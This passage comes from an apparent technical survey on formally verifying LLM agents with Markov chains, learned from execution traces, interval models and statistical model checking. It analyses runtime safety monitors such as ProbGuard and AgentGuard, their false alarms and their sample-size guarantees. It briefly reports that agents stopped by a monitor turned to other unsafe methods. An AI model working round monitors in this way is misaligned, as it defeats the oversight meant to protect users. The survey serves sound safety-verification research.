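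Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three networks for each of three tasks, which were Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a trading task. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of success before the language models saw any list of optimal actions or any result from the model checker, although the models had to redo some answers that were invalid or failed a self-check. The best possible probability on Frozen Lake is 0.822, so the reinforcement-learning policy in the earlier study, which had a 0.18 risk of falling in, was close to optimal. The new models saw the full code of the environment and planned the whole policy in advance, so the results don't show how well they would play if they chose each move themselves.

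A further test shows why the final check matters. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the network to agree with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Only mistakes in states that the taxi visits can affect the result, and one can be enough to cause failure. After the language model received the model checker's result, it repaired the network in one round.

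When a network chooses an unavailable action, the software substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Renaming an action could therefore change the verified probability.

### Adding the conversation to the state

Both of these methods for language models require a memoryless policy. Gross and colleagues justify this by noting that the environment's next state depends only on the current one. Memoryless policies are enough to attain the highest and lowest reachability probabilities in an MDP, but we cannot infer from this how an agent with a memory behaves. A chat agent reads its earlier messages, and it may act differently in the same situation because of what it has already tried or what the user has said.

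*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a function of the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The induced chain can still represent such an agent if each state contains the history as well as the current situation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) models agents this way. The transition formula stays the same, with the larger state in place of s, but the number of states can grow enormously.

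Many agents keep only part of the conversation. An example agent in ARC Prize's *LLM Agents* has a limit of 10 messages. If these were five observations and five replies, a similar agent on Frozen Lake would keep a record of its last five moves. Each move is one of four actions with at most three outcomes, so there could be up to 16 × 12⁵, or about 4 million, states instead of 17. Querying all of them would take about eight days at Gemma 3n's speed in the original experiment, and more than a century at DeepSeek-R1's. If the agent also keeps the exact wording of its replies, every wording produces a different state, and the chain is nearly as large as the prefix tree.

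An engineer could instead store a short summary, such as whether the user has confirmed a deletion. This at most doubles the number of states. As with merged texts, the smaller chain is exact only if the agent behaves the same way after every conversation with the same summary. That holds if the agent receives only the summary, but it is a strong assumption about a language model that reads the full conversation.

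### Where the environment comes from

Every result here also assumes that the environment's probabilities are known. A board game's rules supply them, but an agent that edits code or answers customers has no such rules to draw on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, and concludes that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks. The chains above do give such guarantees, but only for tasks small enough to write down completely.

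Language models can't yet reliably write the environment model from a description. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

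## Agent models learned from execution traces

A company that runs an agent usually has logs of what the agent did and what happened next. The record of one run is called a trace. With enough traces, an engineer can choose a small set of states, count how often the agent moved between them to estimate the transition probabilities, and run a model checker on the resulting Markov chain. This method requires neither token probabilities nor written rules for the environment, which are unavailable for many deployed agents.

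### From a log to a chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds such chains to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The engineer first chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. The three here are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the time limit. Each logged situation becomes a list of three answers, and situations with the same answers become one state. Verification researchers call this predicate abstraction. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, so at most eight here, and the engineer removes any that can't occur.

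The next step is counting. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", so the chain gives this move a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. A move that never occurs in the log would get probability 0, and the chain would treat it as impossible, which is dangerous if the move leads to a failure. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to the count of every possible move:

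probability of moving from i to j = (moves from i to j + α) / (all moves from i + α × number of possible moves from i)

ProbGuard sets the smoothing parameter α to 1, and an expert specifies which moves are possible. If the state above had three possible moves, smoothing would change 31/184 to 32/187 and give a possible move that never occurred a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%.

Smoothing can have a large effect when the log is small. Suppose 30 traces each pass once through a state with three possible moves, one of which is unsafe and was never taken. Smoothing gives the unsafe move a probability of 1/33, or 3%. If the task passes through four such states, the predicted probability of staying safe is (32/33)⁴, or about 0.88, although all 30 runs were safe.

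While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and PRISM's result for the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, so a higher θ makes ProbGuard stricter. In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.86. With θ = 0.9, the agent gets a warning and can turn the stove off before leaving.

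### Warning times and false alarms in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in two domains. The first was Apollo, an open-source driving system, which they ran in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so this test shows only that the method can work on other kinds of system. The team learned each chain from 30 traces and measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the alarm came. The table summarises the average warning times in seven scenarios and the false-alarm rate on separate safe runs.

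| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the alarm did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. The warning times at θ = 0.3 are a fair measure because there were no false alarms at that setting. They range from 0.01 seconds, which is far too short for anyone to react, to a useful 15.84 seconds.

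In one collision scenario, the chain gives a slow-moving car a collision risk of 47% when no vehicle with priority is ahead and 57% when one is. Whether these situations trigger an alarm depends on the threshold. At θ = 0.7 both do, at 0.5 only the second does, and at 0.3 neither does. Wang and colleagues call these probabilities well calibrated, but they report no comparison with how often collisions followed.

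### Fewer unsafe runs, fewer finished tasks

The second domain was simulated household tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of unsafe runs among those that were either unsafe or completed, assuming no run was both.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
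| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |

The strictest setting prevents 94% of the unsafe runs, but the agent then finishes only about one task in ten. Stopping runs at random would reduce the unsafe and completion rates in the same proportion and leave the unsafe share at 41%, whereas ProbGuard lowers it to 20%. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 halves both rates but leaves the share unchanged, so the extra strictness works no better than stopping half of the remaining runs at random.

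Warning the agent works better here than stopping it at θ = 0.3, with about as many tasks completed and half as many unsafe runs. However, the chain comes from traces collected beforehand, so it can't predict how the agent behaves after reading a warning.

These results come from one small model on one set of tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a less encouraging study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents turned to other unsafe methods, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a mistake or a violation.

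### The fitted chain repeats the observed failure rate

A learned chain can get the file-deletion agent's risk wrong. In one version, the agent's true probability of deleting the file is 0.06 from the start and 0.50 once it has asked for clarification.

Suppose a log of 1,000 runs matches this agent's probabilities exactly. There are 20 immediate deletions, 900 immediate confirmation requests and 80 clarifications, of which 40 lead to a deletion and 40 to a confirmation request. An engineer whose predicates don't record whether a clarification has taken place will merge the two situations into one state, "the agent decides what to do". The log contains 1,080 such decisions, with 60 deletions, 80 clarifications and 940 confirmation requests. The risk x in the fitted chain therefore satisfies

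x = 60/1,080 + (80/1,080)x,

which gives x = 60/1,000 = 0.06.

The chain gives a 0.06 probability of the agent becoming unsafe, which is correct from the start. But the chain uses the same state for the start and for the point after a clarification, so it also gives 0.06 after a clarification, where the true probability is 0.50. A monitor with θ = 0.9 would then calculate a 0.94 probability of staying safe and let the agent continue.

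The correct figure from the start is no coincidence. Suppose there are N complete runs, all beginning in the same state and ending either at the first failure or at completion. Let n(i) be the number of visits to state i, and n(i→j) the number of moves from i to j. Each visit to i is either the beginning of a run or an arrival from some state, so

n(i) = N × start(i) + sum over all states k of n(k→i),

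where start(i) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. Without smoothing, the fitted probability p(k, i) is n(k→i) / n(k). Dividing the equation by N and writing v(i) for n(i)/N gives

v(i) = start(i) + sum over all states k of v(k) × p(k, i).

The expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution because every state in the log leads to an end. The fitted chain therefore visits each state as often, on average, as the real runs did. Its probability of ending in failure is the sum of v(i) × p(i, failure) over all states. Each term equals n(i→failure)/N, so the total is the number of failed runs divided by N.

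The proof holds for any agent, with or without memory, and for any choice of states. An engineer who only wants the overall risk can therefore count the failed runs without building the chain. For the same reason, a match between the chain's result and the observed failure rate is not evidence that the states are well chosen. Smoothing makes the two values differ (with α = 1, the merged chain gives 0.0609), but it adds no information about the agent.

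A fitted chain can add information about the risk from an intermediate state, which a monitor needs, or about the effect of changed conditions. Both uses depend on how the states are defined. Suppose the developer halves the rate of clarifications and makes the agent ask for confirmation instead. The true risk falls from 0.06 to 0.04, but the same change in the merged chain lowers its risk only to 0.058, because the chain doesn't capture the danger of clarifications. Probabilities over a short horizon can also be wrong. The merged chain gives a 0.056 probability of deletion at the first decision, when the true probability is 0.02.

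### A chain without a completion state

The result also requires the chain to include every way a run can end. For *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected 357 traces of an agent built on Claude Sonnet carrying out office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. They sorted situations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A run that reaches "violated" stays there, but the chain has no state for a completed task. The chain therefore gives every agent a probability of 1 of eventually violating safety, and Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will do so if left unsupervised.

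The traces don't support this conclusion, since only 4 of the 90 system-administration runs contain a violation. If the chain had a completion state, an unsmoothed fit to those 90 runs would give a risk of 4/90 (4.4%) from the start. The published chain has no such state, so an agent that has finished its task in effect keeps working forever, and any small risk per step makes an eventual violation certain. The paper's monitor avoids this problem by calculating the risk over only the next few steps.

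Dhodapkar and Pishori's data also contain a real case of misleading merged states. In the chain for all tasks together, an agent at the "mild" risk level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but one at the much worse "critical" level has only a 29.5% chance. They give two reasons. First, an agent at "mild" has a 13% chance of jumping straight to a violation at each step, while one at "critical" stays where it is 93% of the time. Second, the "mild" level is especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The five-step figure for "mild" is 85.1% in those tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging, so the combined 46.3% describes neither group. With separate chains for each type of task, "mild" no longer ranks as riskier than "critical".

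### How many traces the guarantee needs

ProbGuard comes with a sample-size guarantee. With enough data, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the log yields a chain whose computed risk is within ε of the true one. The required number of visits to each state i is at least

(1.1 × B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [1/4 − (d − 2ε/3)²].

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and d is the largest distance between 1/2 and any estimated transition probability out of i. The factor B measures how much the chain can amplify a small error in one probability. Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.001 at each step, finishes with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. Its overall probability of failure is 0.5. If the per-step failure probability is estimated as 0.0005 instead, the computed overall probability is 1/3. The error of 0.0005 changes the result by about 0.17 because the agent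 goes through the same state hundreds of times.

The guarantee requires the agent to behave as a Markov chain over the chosen states, which rules out the merged example above. The runs must be independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will operate. The expert's list of possible moves must be correct. Smoothing must add no more than a tenth to the sampling error, hence the 1.1. The requirement being checked must be about reaching or avoiding certain states.

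The experiments used smaller samples than required. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues say the household tasks require between 530 and 10⁵ traces, but they used 30 per task. Even the stove state, with 184 recorded moves, would fall short. If the chain has four states and the stove state has two possible moves, the formula requires about 221 visits to it when B is 1, the lowest value in these experiments.

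The upper figure of 10⁵ also looks too low. The highest value of B for the household chains was 481, and with that value the formula requires at least 15 million visits to every state. 10⁵ traces would be enough only if each visited every state about 150 times on average.

In the driving tests B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because the car stayed in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore used unsmoothed counts there and relied on another theorem, which requires only 185 to 1,016 traces, but they again used 30. That theorem applies to the probability of failure from the start, and its proof relies on the fitted chain reproducing the observed share of failures. The monitor, however, compares θ with the probability from the current state, so the guarantee would not cover the alarms even with 1,016 traces.

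Wang and colleagues say they deliberately used only 30 traces and ran the tests to check whether the monitor is useful in practice. They also warn that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from poorly chosen states. The results above are therefore experimental evidence without a formal guarantee.

### When merging is exact

Merging states is exact if the merged states have the same labels and the same total probability of moving to each group of states. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability. In symbols, for any two states s and t in the same group and for every group G,

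sum over u in G of P(s, u) = sum over u in G of P(t, u).

The first version of the file agent satisfies this condition because it behaves the same after a clarification as it did at the start. The second version doesn't, because its probability of moving to "deleted" is 0.02 in one situation and 0.50 in the other.

The stove example fails too. The state "stove on, agent out of the kitchen, limit not yet reached" covers an agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago. The second is much closer to breaking the rule, but the chain gives both the same probability of staying safe. More traces would not help, because neither the predicates nor the counts include how long the agent has been away.

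If the condition fails, a fitted chain averages the merged situations according to how often each occurs in the log. Verification researchers have traditionally merged states more cautiously. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes an abstraction as a smaller model that conservatively approximates the original. A conservative model of the file agent could leave open, at every decision, which of the two behaviours applies. The highest risk is then the solution of x = max(0.02 + 0.08x, 0.5), which is 0.5, and the lowest is about 0.022. This range contains both true values, 0.06 and 0.50, so it would not have misled the monitor, but it is too wide to be very useful.

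### Testing for memory

An engineer can test for memory by checking whether states before the current one help predict the next. In the file example, the merged chain predicts that a deletion will immediately follow 5.6% of the 80 clarifications, or about 4, but the log contains 40 such deletions. A second-order model, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it, would fit this log far better.

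Second-order models have more probabilities to estimate than first-order models, so they always fit at least as well. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this with the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and subtracts a penalty for each estimated quantity. Its program, TraceToChain, accepts a chain only if the first-order model scores better and a second test shows no clear difference between predicted and observed times to success.

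The second test alone would miss the problem in the file example. The agent asks for confirmation at its first decision with probability 0.90, compared with 0.87 in the merged chain. The probability that it has asked by its second decision is 0.94, compared with 0.935 in the chain. With 1,000 runs in each sample, the test rejects the chain at the usual 5% level only if the gap is at least about 0.06. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that the test accepted all seven fitted chains in its experiments, but the traces came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves raw traces from agent benchmarks to future work.

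In a first-order chain, the one-step probabilities determine the two-step probabilities, so another check is to calculate the two-step probabilities and compare them with the log. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to hidden states inferred from the output of reasoning models. The match was closer than for randomly shuffled sequences, which shows that the order of the states carries information but not that one step of memory is enough. A direct comparison of first-order and second-order models is better evidence, and it favoured the first-order model in the large majority of runs.

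Dhodapkar and Pishori found clear evidence of memory in real agent traces. A statistical test rejected the first-order assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one (p < 0.001). The first-order model predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, the second-order model 81.6% and the third-order model 83.6%. Yet a monitor built on the second-order model gave the same results as their original one, detecting 94.7% of violations and raising false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. This comparison of monitors used only 72 traces and one threshold setting, and the underlying probabilities may still differ.

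If the log is small, failing to detect memory is only weak evidence that the agent has none. In 30 runs of the file agent, we would expect only two or three clarifications, which is too few to show that the agent behaves differently after them.

### What adding history costs

The simplest fix for the file agent is to add the predicate "has asked for clarification". The chain then gives the correct 0.06 from the start and 0.50 after a clarification. Adding a predicate at most doubles the number of states, whereas a second-order model, which replaces every state with a pair of states, can square it.

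ProbGuard stores the results for each state in advance, so a decision takes only about 13 milliseconds with 8 states and less than 50 with 32. Data is a bigger constraint than computing time, because each state needs its own counts. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated their main chain from 2,375 moves, an average of 475 for each of the five risk levels but only 95 for each of the 25 pairs of levels. They derived the levels from 60 more detailed states. Using pairs of those would give 3,600 states, which is more than the number of moves.

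When only the requirement depends on some part of the history, that part can be added to the model without more data. One of the traffic rules that Wang and colleagues test requires a car to stop within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, of seeing a yellow light ahead at a stop line. They add a countdown to the learned chain, and because the countdown follows fixed rules, there are no new probabilities to estimate. But the chain still gives a car in the same learned state the same probability of stopping in the first cycle as in the last.

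Choosing good predicates takes domain knowledge, and researchers have begun to automate the choice. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the states from the traces.

### AgentGuard and the agent's own choices

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a model of an agent while the agent is running. The developer defines the states and inserts a call that logs each move as a state, an action and a next state. AgentGuard updates the observed frequencies after each move, and at intervals it translates the model into PRISM's language and checks it with Storm. If a result crosses a limit, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

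Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The states are stages of the work, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the actions are the tools. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how accurate the predictions are.

AgentGuard learns an MDP that assigns probabilities to each tool's outcomes but not to the agent's choice of tool. Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict the chance of a fix. But that maximum assumes the agent makes the best possible choice of tools, which it may not. In one of his examples, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose these lead to a fix with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, while the maximum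 is 0.6.

The error can be much larger for loops. Koohestani suggests that a very high minimum expected number of steps would reveal an agent going round in circles. But if the agent keeps choosing a useless tool when a useful one is available, the minimum stays low, because it is calculated as if the agent chose the useful one. Conversely, the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix can be too high, because it is 1 whenever the agent could keep using other tools forever, even if it never does so in practice.

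To predict what the agent will do, the engineer has to fix the choice of tools at the observed frequencies, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The chain's probability of failure from the initial state again equals the observed failure rate if the log consists of complete runs. The MDP is more useful for checking whether a different rule for choosing tools would do better, provided that each tool's outcome depends only on the recorded state.

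## Verification when transition probabilities are only estimated

A certified interval from a truncated chain has no sampling error, because the tool reads every probability directly from the language model. But the probabilities in a chain learned from a log are estimates, and a second log of the same agent would give slightly different ones. If an engineer enters them in a model checker as exact values, the checker returns a single number with no indication of how far off it may be. The engineer can instead give each transition a range of probabilities and carry the ranges through the calculation, or skip the chain and count how often whole runs fail.

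### An interval for one transition

The household agent in the log of Wang and colleagues turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from one state, a share of 0.168. The Wilson score interval is a common way to turn such a count into a range. With n observations, an observed share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For the stove, this gives an interval of 0.121 to 0.229. The 95% means that if an engineer collected many logs and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true probability.

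*Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks* (2009) uses Wilson's interval because it performs well with small samples and extreme probabilities. But Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that Wilson's interval guarantees its confidence level only on average over all possible true probabilities. Suppose a dangerous move has a true probability of 0.0009. It occurs at least once in 184 visits about 15% of the time, and when it does, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is at least 0.00096. The interval therefore misses the true value about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

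The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true probability at least as often as its confidence level states, whatever that probability is. It excludes only the probabilities under which a count at least as extreme as the observed one would be too unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality also gives this guarantee, with a simpler formula, p ± √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the permitted chance of error, but its intervals are wider.

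| Method | 31 of 184 | 0 of 184 | Where the 95% holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.121 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.020 | On average |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.117 to 0.231 | 0 to 0.020 | For every true probability |
| Hoeffding | 0.068 to 0.269 | 0 to 0.100 | For every true probability |

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for verification. They report that a corrected version of Wilson's interval can still contain the true probability slightly less often than the stated confidence level when that level is high and the true probability is near 0 or 1.

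### Moves that never appear in the log

A move that never occurred in 184 visits may still have a probability of up to 0.02. Smoothing would replace the zero estimate with a small positive number, but it wouldn't give an upper limit on the probability.

How much this matters depends on the horizon. Suppose the unseen move is a failure and the agent stays in the same state until it fails. Over 20 steps, the probability of failure is between 0 and about 0.33. Without a step limit, it is 0 if the move is impossible and 1 if it is possible, and we can't tell which from the log. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* with a coin that has so far landed only on tails. No finite number of tails rules out heads, so nobody can say whether heads will eventually appear.

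A guarantee without a step limit therefore needs outside information, either a reliable list of the possible moves or a known minimum probability for every possible move. If the minimum is 0.01, 299 visits give a 95% chance of seeing any particular move. If it is 0.001, the engineer needs 2,995 visits. Such a minimum is hard to defend for a language-model agent, because plain sampling gives every reply a positive probability, however small.

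*Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes bootstrap intervals for Markov chains fitted to agent traces. A bootstrap randomly resamples traces from the original log to make new logs, and refits the chain to each one. This shows how much the estimates vary, but a transition missing from the original log will be missing from every new log. The paper also gives credible intervals, which require assuming a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify such an assumption for Markov models in general.

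### Interval models

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of one probability. It represents every Markov chain whose probabilities lie within the bounds and sum to 1 in each state. An interval MDP does the same for each action in each state. Researchers assume that an opponent called nature picks the unknown probabilities to make the result as bad as possible.

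*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, in which the transition probabilities at a state stay the same each time a run returns to it, from dynamic uncertainty, in which they can change. An interval estimated from a log describes one fixed unknown probability, so the static version fits. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a dynamic version, in which the probabilities can be different after every possible history. For reachability without a step limit, both versions give the same bounds, because fixed probabilities are enough to produce the best and worst cases. With a step limit, the dynamic bounds can be wider, because the worst-case probabilities may depend on how many steps are left.

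Interval models also let the probabilities in each state vary independently, which can make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a task has two stages. Version A of an agent fails with probability 0.03 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and version B has the reverse. Either version fails overall with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.040. An interval model only records that each stage fails with probability 0.01 to 0.03, so its worst case uses 0.03 for both stages and gives about 0.059. Both versions meet a requirement that the overall failure probability be at most 0.05, but the interval model can't establish this.

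However, this independence assumption, called rectangularity, gives models that are easier to solve than the alternatives, though more conservative, according to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction that shares its title with the survey by Suilen and colleagues, shows that rectangular models are the only ones that a Bellman equation can solve for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

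Robust value iteration solves these models. It works like ordinary value iteration, except that nature chooses the probabilities again before each update:

x(s) = max over all permitted P of the sum over t of P(s, t) × x(t)

Here x(s) is the current bound on the probability of failure from state s. To find the worst P, the program first assigns each next state the lower bound on its transition probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order from the highest x to the lowest, moving on whenever a state reaches its upper bound. Reversing the order gives the best case.

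The computation scales well, and Bahmani and colleagues solved interval MDPs with up to 14.9 million transitions. Most of their results require stable models, in which the lower bound on the probability of every possible transition is above zero, so no choice of probabilities within the intervals can rule out a transition. They argue that models learned from data satisfy this because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But a model built only from observed transitions leaves out unseen failures, which a safety claim has to cover.

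### The file agent with estimated probabilities

Suppose that at each decision the file agent has a probability between 0.01 and 0.04 of deleting without asking and between 0.05 and 0.12 of asking for clarification, and that it otherwise asks for confirmation. The probability that it asks for confirmation is then between 0.84 and 0.94.

The three lower bounds add up to 0.90, leaving 0.10 to distribute. In the worst case, deletion is raised first, to 0.04, then clarification to 0.12, and confirmation stays at 0.84. Starting from zero, the bound on the risk rises to 0.04, then to 0.04 + 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.0448, then to 0.0454, and converges to 0.04 / 0.88, or about 0.045. In the best case, all of the 0.10 goes to confirmation, and the risk is 0.01 / 0.95, or about 0.011.

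The requirement "at most 0.05" is therefore established, because even the worst case meets it. "At most 0.01" is refuted, because even the best case exceeds it. "At most 0.02" is undecided, because only some permitted chains meet it. Budde and colleagues use the same three answers (yes, no and unknown) for any test based on a confidence interval.

An undecided requirement can take many runs to settle. If the agent's true risk is 0.0217, as in the original model, it exceeds the limit of 0.02 by only 0.0017, and an engineer would need about 27,000 runs for a 50% chance of showing that the requirement fails.

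*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) encountered this problem when comparing actions that language-model agents can take to recover from a failure. In simulations where the true success rates differed by 40 percentage points, a certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality identified the best action in 97.9% of cases after 128 trials per action. When the difference was 6 points, it did so in fewer than 0.1% of cases, even with 512 trials. The success rates of real recovery actions typically differ by 5 to 10 points, so certifying the best action would take hundreds or thousands of runs for each.

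If the user's wording is an open choice, the model becomes an interval MDP. Suppose terse requests raise the deletion range to between 0.06 and 0.16 and leave the clarification range unchanged. The bound that covers every user is the risk under the choices of wording and the transition probabilities, within their ranges, that make failure most likely. This maximum risk is 0.16 / 0.88, or about 0.18. If the developer controls the choice instead, for example between two tools, the aim is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case risk.

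### Dividing the confidence among many transitions

The bounds on the risk are reliable only if all the intervals are correct. With 100 separate 95% confidence intervals, about five would be wrong on average. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the intervals. This works because the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong (the union bound).

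The file model has two intervals, one for deletion and one for clarification, so each gets an error of 2.5%. A log of 400 decisions with 8 deletions and 32 clarifications would give roughly the ranges used above. In a model with 100 intervals, each would get 0.05%, and Wilson's interval for the stove would widen from 0.12–0.23 to 0.09–0.28.

This widening slows down as the model grows. With Hoeffding's inequality, intervals for a model with 100 transitions are 1.5 times as wide as for a single transition, and with 10,000 transitions they are 1.9 times as wide. Spreading the data over many states widens the intervals far more. If the observations in a log are split equally among 100 states, each state's intervals are about ten times as wide as they would be if one state had all the observations.

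Some transitions need no share of the allowed error probability. When a state has only one possible next state, there is nothing to estimate, and when it has two, an interval for one transition probability determines the interval for the other. Meggendorfer and colleagues also skip states from which the outcome is already certain. Leaving out these estimates and using better intervals reduced the number of samples in their experiments by up to a factor of 100.

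### Counting whole runs

Statistical model checking in its original form estimates the share of whole runs that fail, without estimating transition probabilities. The agent may have any kind of memory, because the method uses only the outcome of each run. The runs must be independent and take place under the same conditions.

The log of 400 decisions contains 368 complete runs, because each of its 32 clarifications led to another decision. Eight of these runs ended in deletion, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.009 to 0.042 for the probability of deletion. The interval model gave 0.011 to 0.045, which is no narrower, and it also assumes that the agent behaves the same after a clarification as before.

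Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ after ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. With ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs, whatever the true probability. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, in the worst case where half the runs fail. If about 2% fail, roughly 900 runs are enough, but the tester doesn't know the failure rate in advance. A valid solution is to use part of the permitted 5% error probability for a rough first estimate, then plan the remaining runs from that estimate.

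*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) applies Hoeffding's inequality to a language model that proposes responses to cyberattacks. The method samples actions, finds the share that are hallucinated, and bounds the difference between this share and the true probability. With 100 samples, the margin at 95% confidence would be about ±0.14. The bound assumes that the actions are independent draws with the same probability of hallucination, so it gives little information about incidents unlike those in the sample.

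Running time is a serious limit for language models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used the tool MultiVeStA on a simulated population in which a language model controlled one agent. The tool stopped after 20 simulations, which took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the version without a language model. At that speed, 9,701 simulations would take about 50 days. The 95% confidence is also doubtful, because MultiVeStA keeps sampling until its interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues classify this rule as unsound. In their survey, only two of the ten tools that set the number of runs automatically used a sound method by default, and PRISM was not one of them.

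### Looking at the data more than once

Checking the interval after every few runs and stopping when it looks good can make the result less reliable than its stated confidence level. Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 299 runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 runs without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. If the tester had planned for 473 runs, the tester could accept one failure at the same confidence level.

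Now suppose the tester plans for 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473. Either number would be correct if the tester had fixed it from the start. But an agent with a true failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6% of the time. Kueffner and colleagues show that if a tester keeps extending the test and recomputing a standard interval forever, the interval will almost certainly exclude the true value at some point. They found this mistake in most earlier methods that alternate between sampling an MDP and checking the resulting interval model.

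Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, however long the series runs. The tester can therefore check the result after every sample and stop at any time. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best program, partly because it chooses which parts of the model to sample. A monitor such as AgentGuard, which keeps rechecking its model, would need such intervals to attach a valid confidence level to its warnings.

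If the only question is whether a requirement holds, a sequential test can answer it with fewer runs. The best known, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two failure rates fit the data and stops once one fits clearly better. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the test compares rates of 0.04 and 0.06 with a 5% chance of error either way. The file agent, whose true risk is 0.0217, would pass after about 250 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs would need nearly 1,300. However, the chance of a wrong answer may exceed 5% if the true rate lies between 0.04 and 0.06.

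### Rare failures

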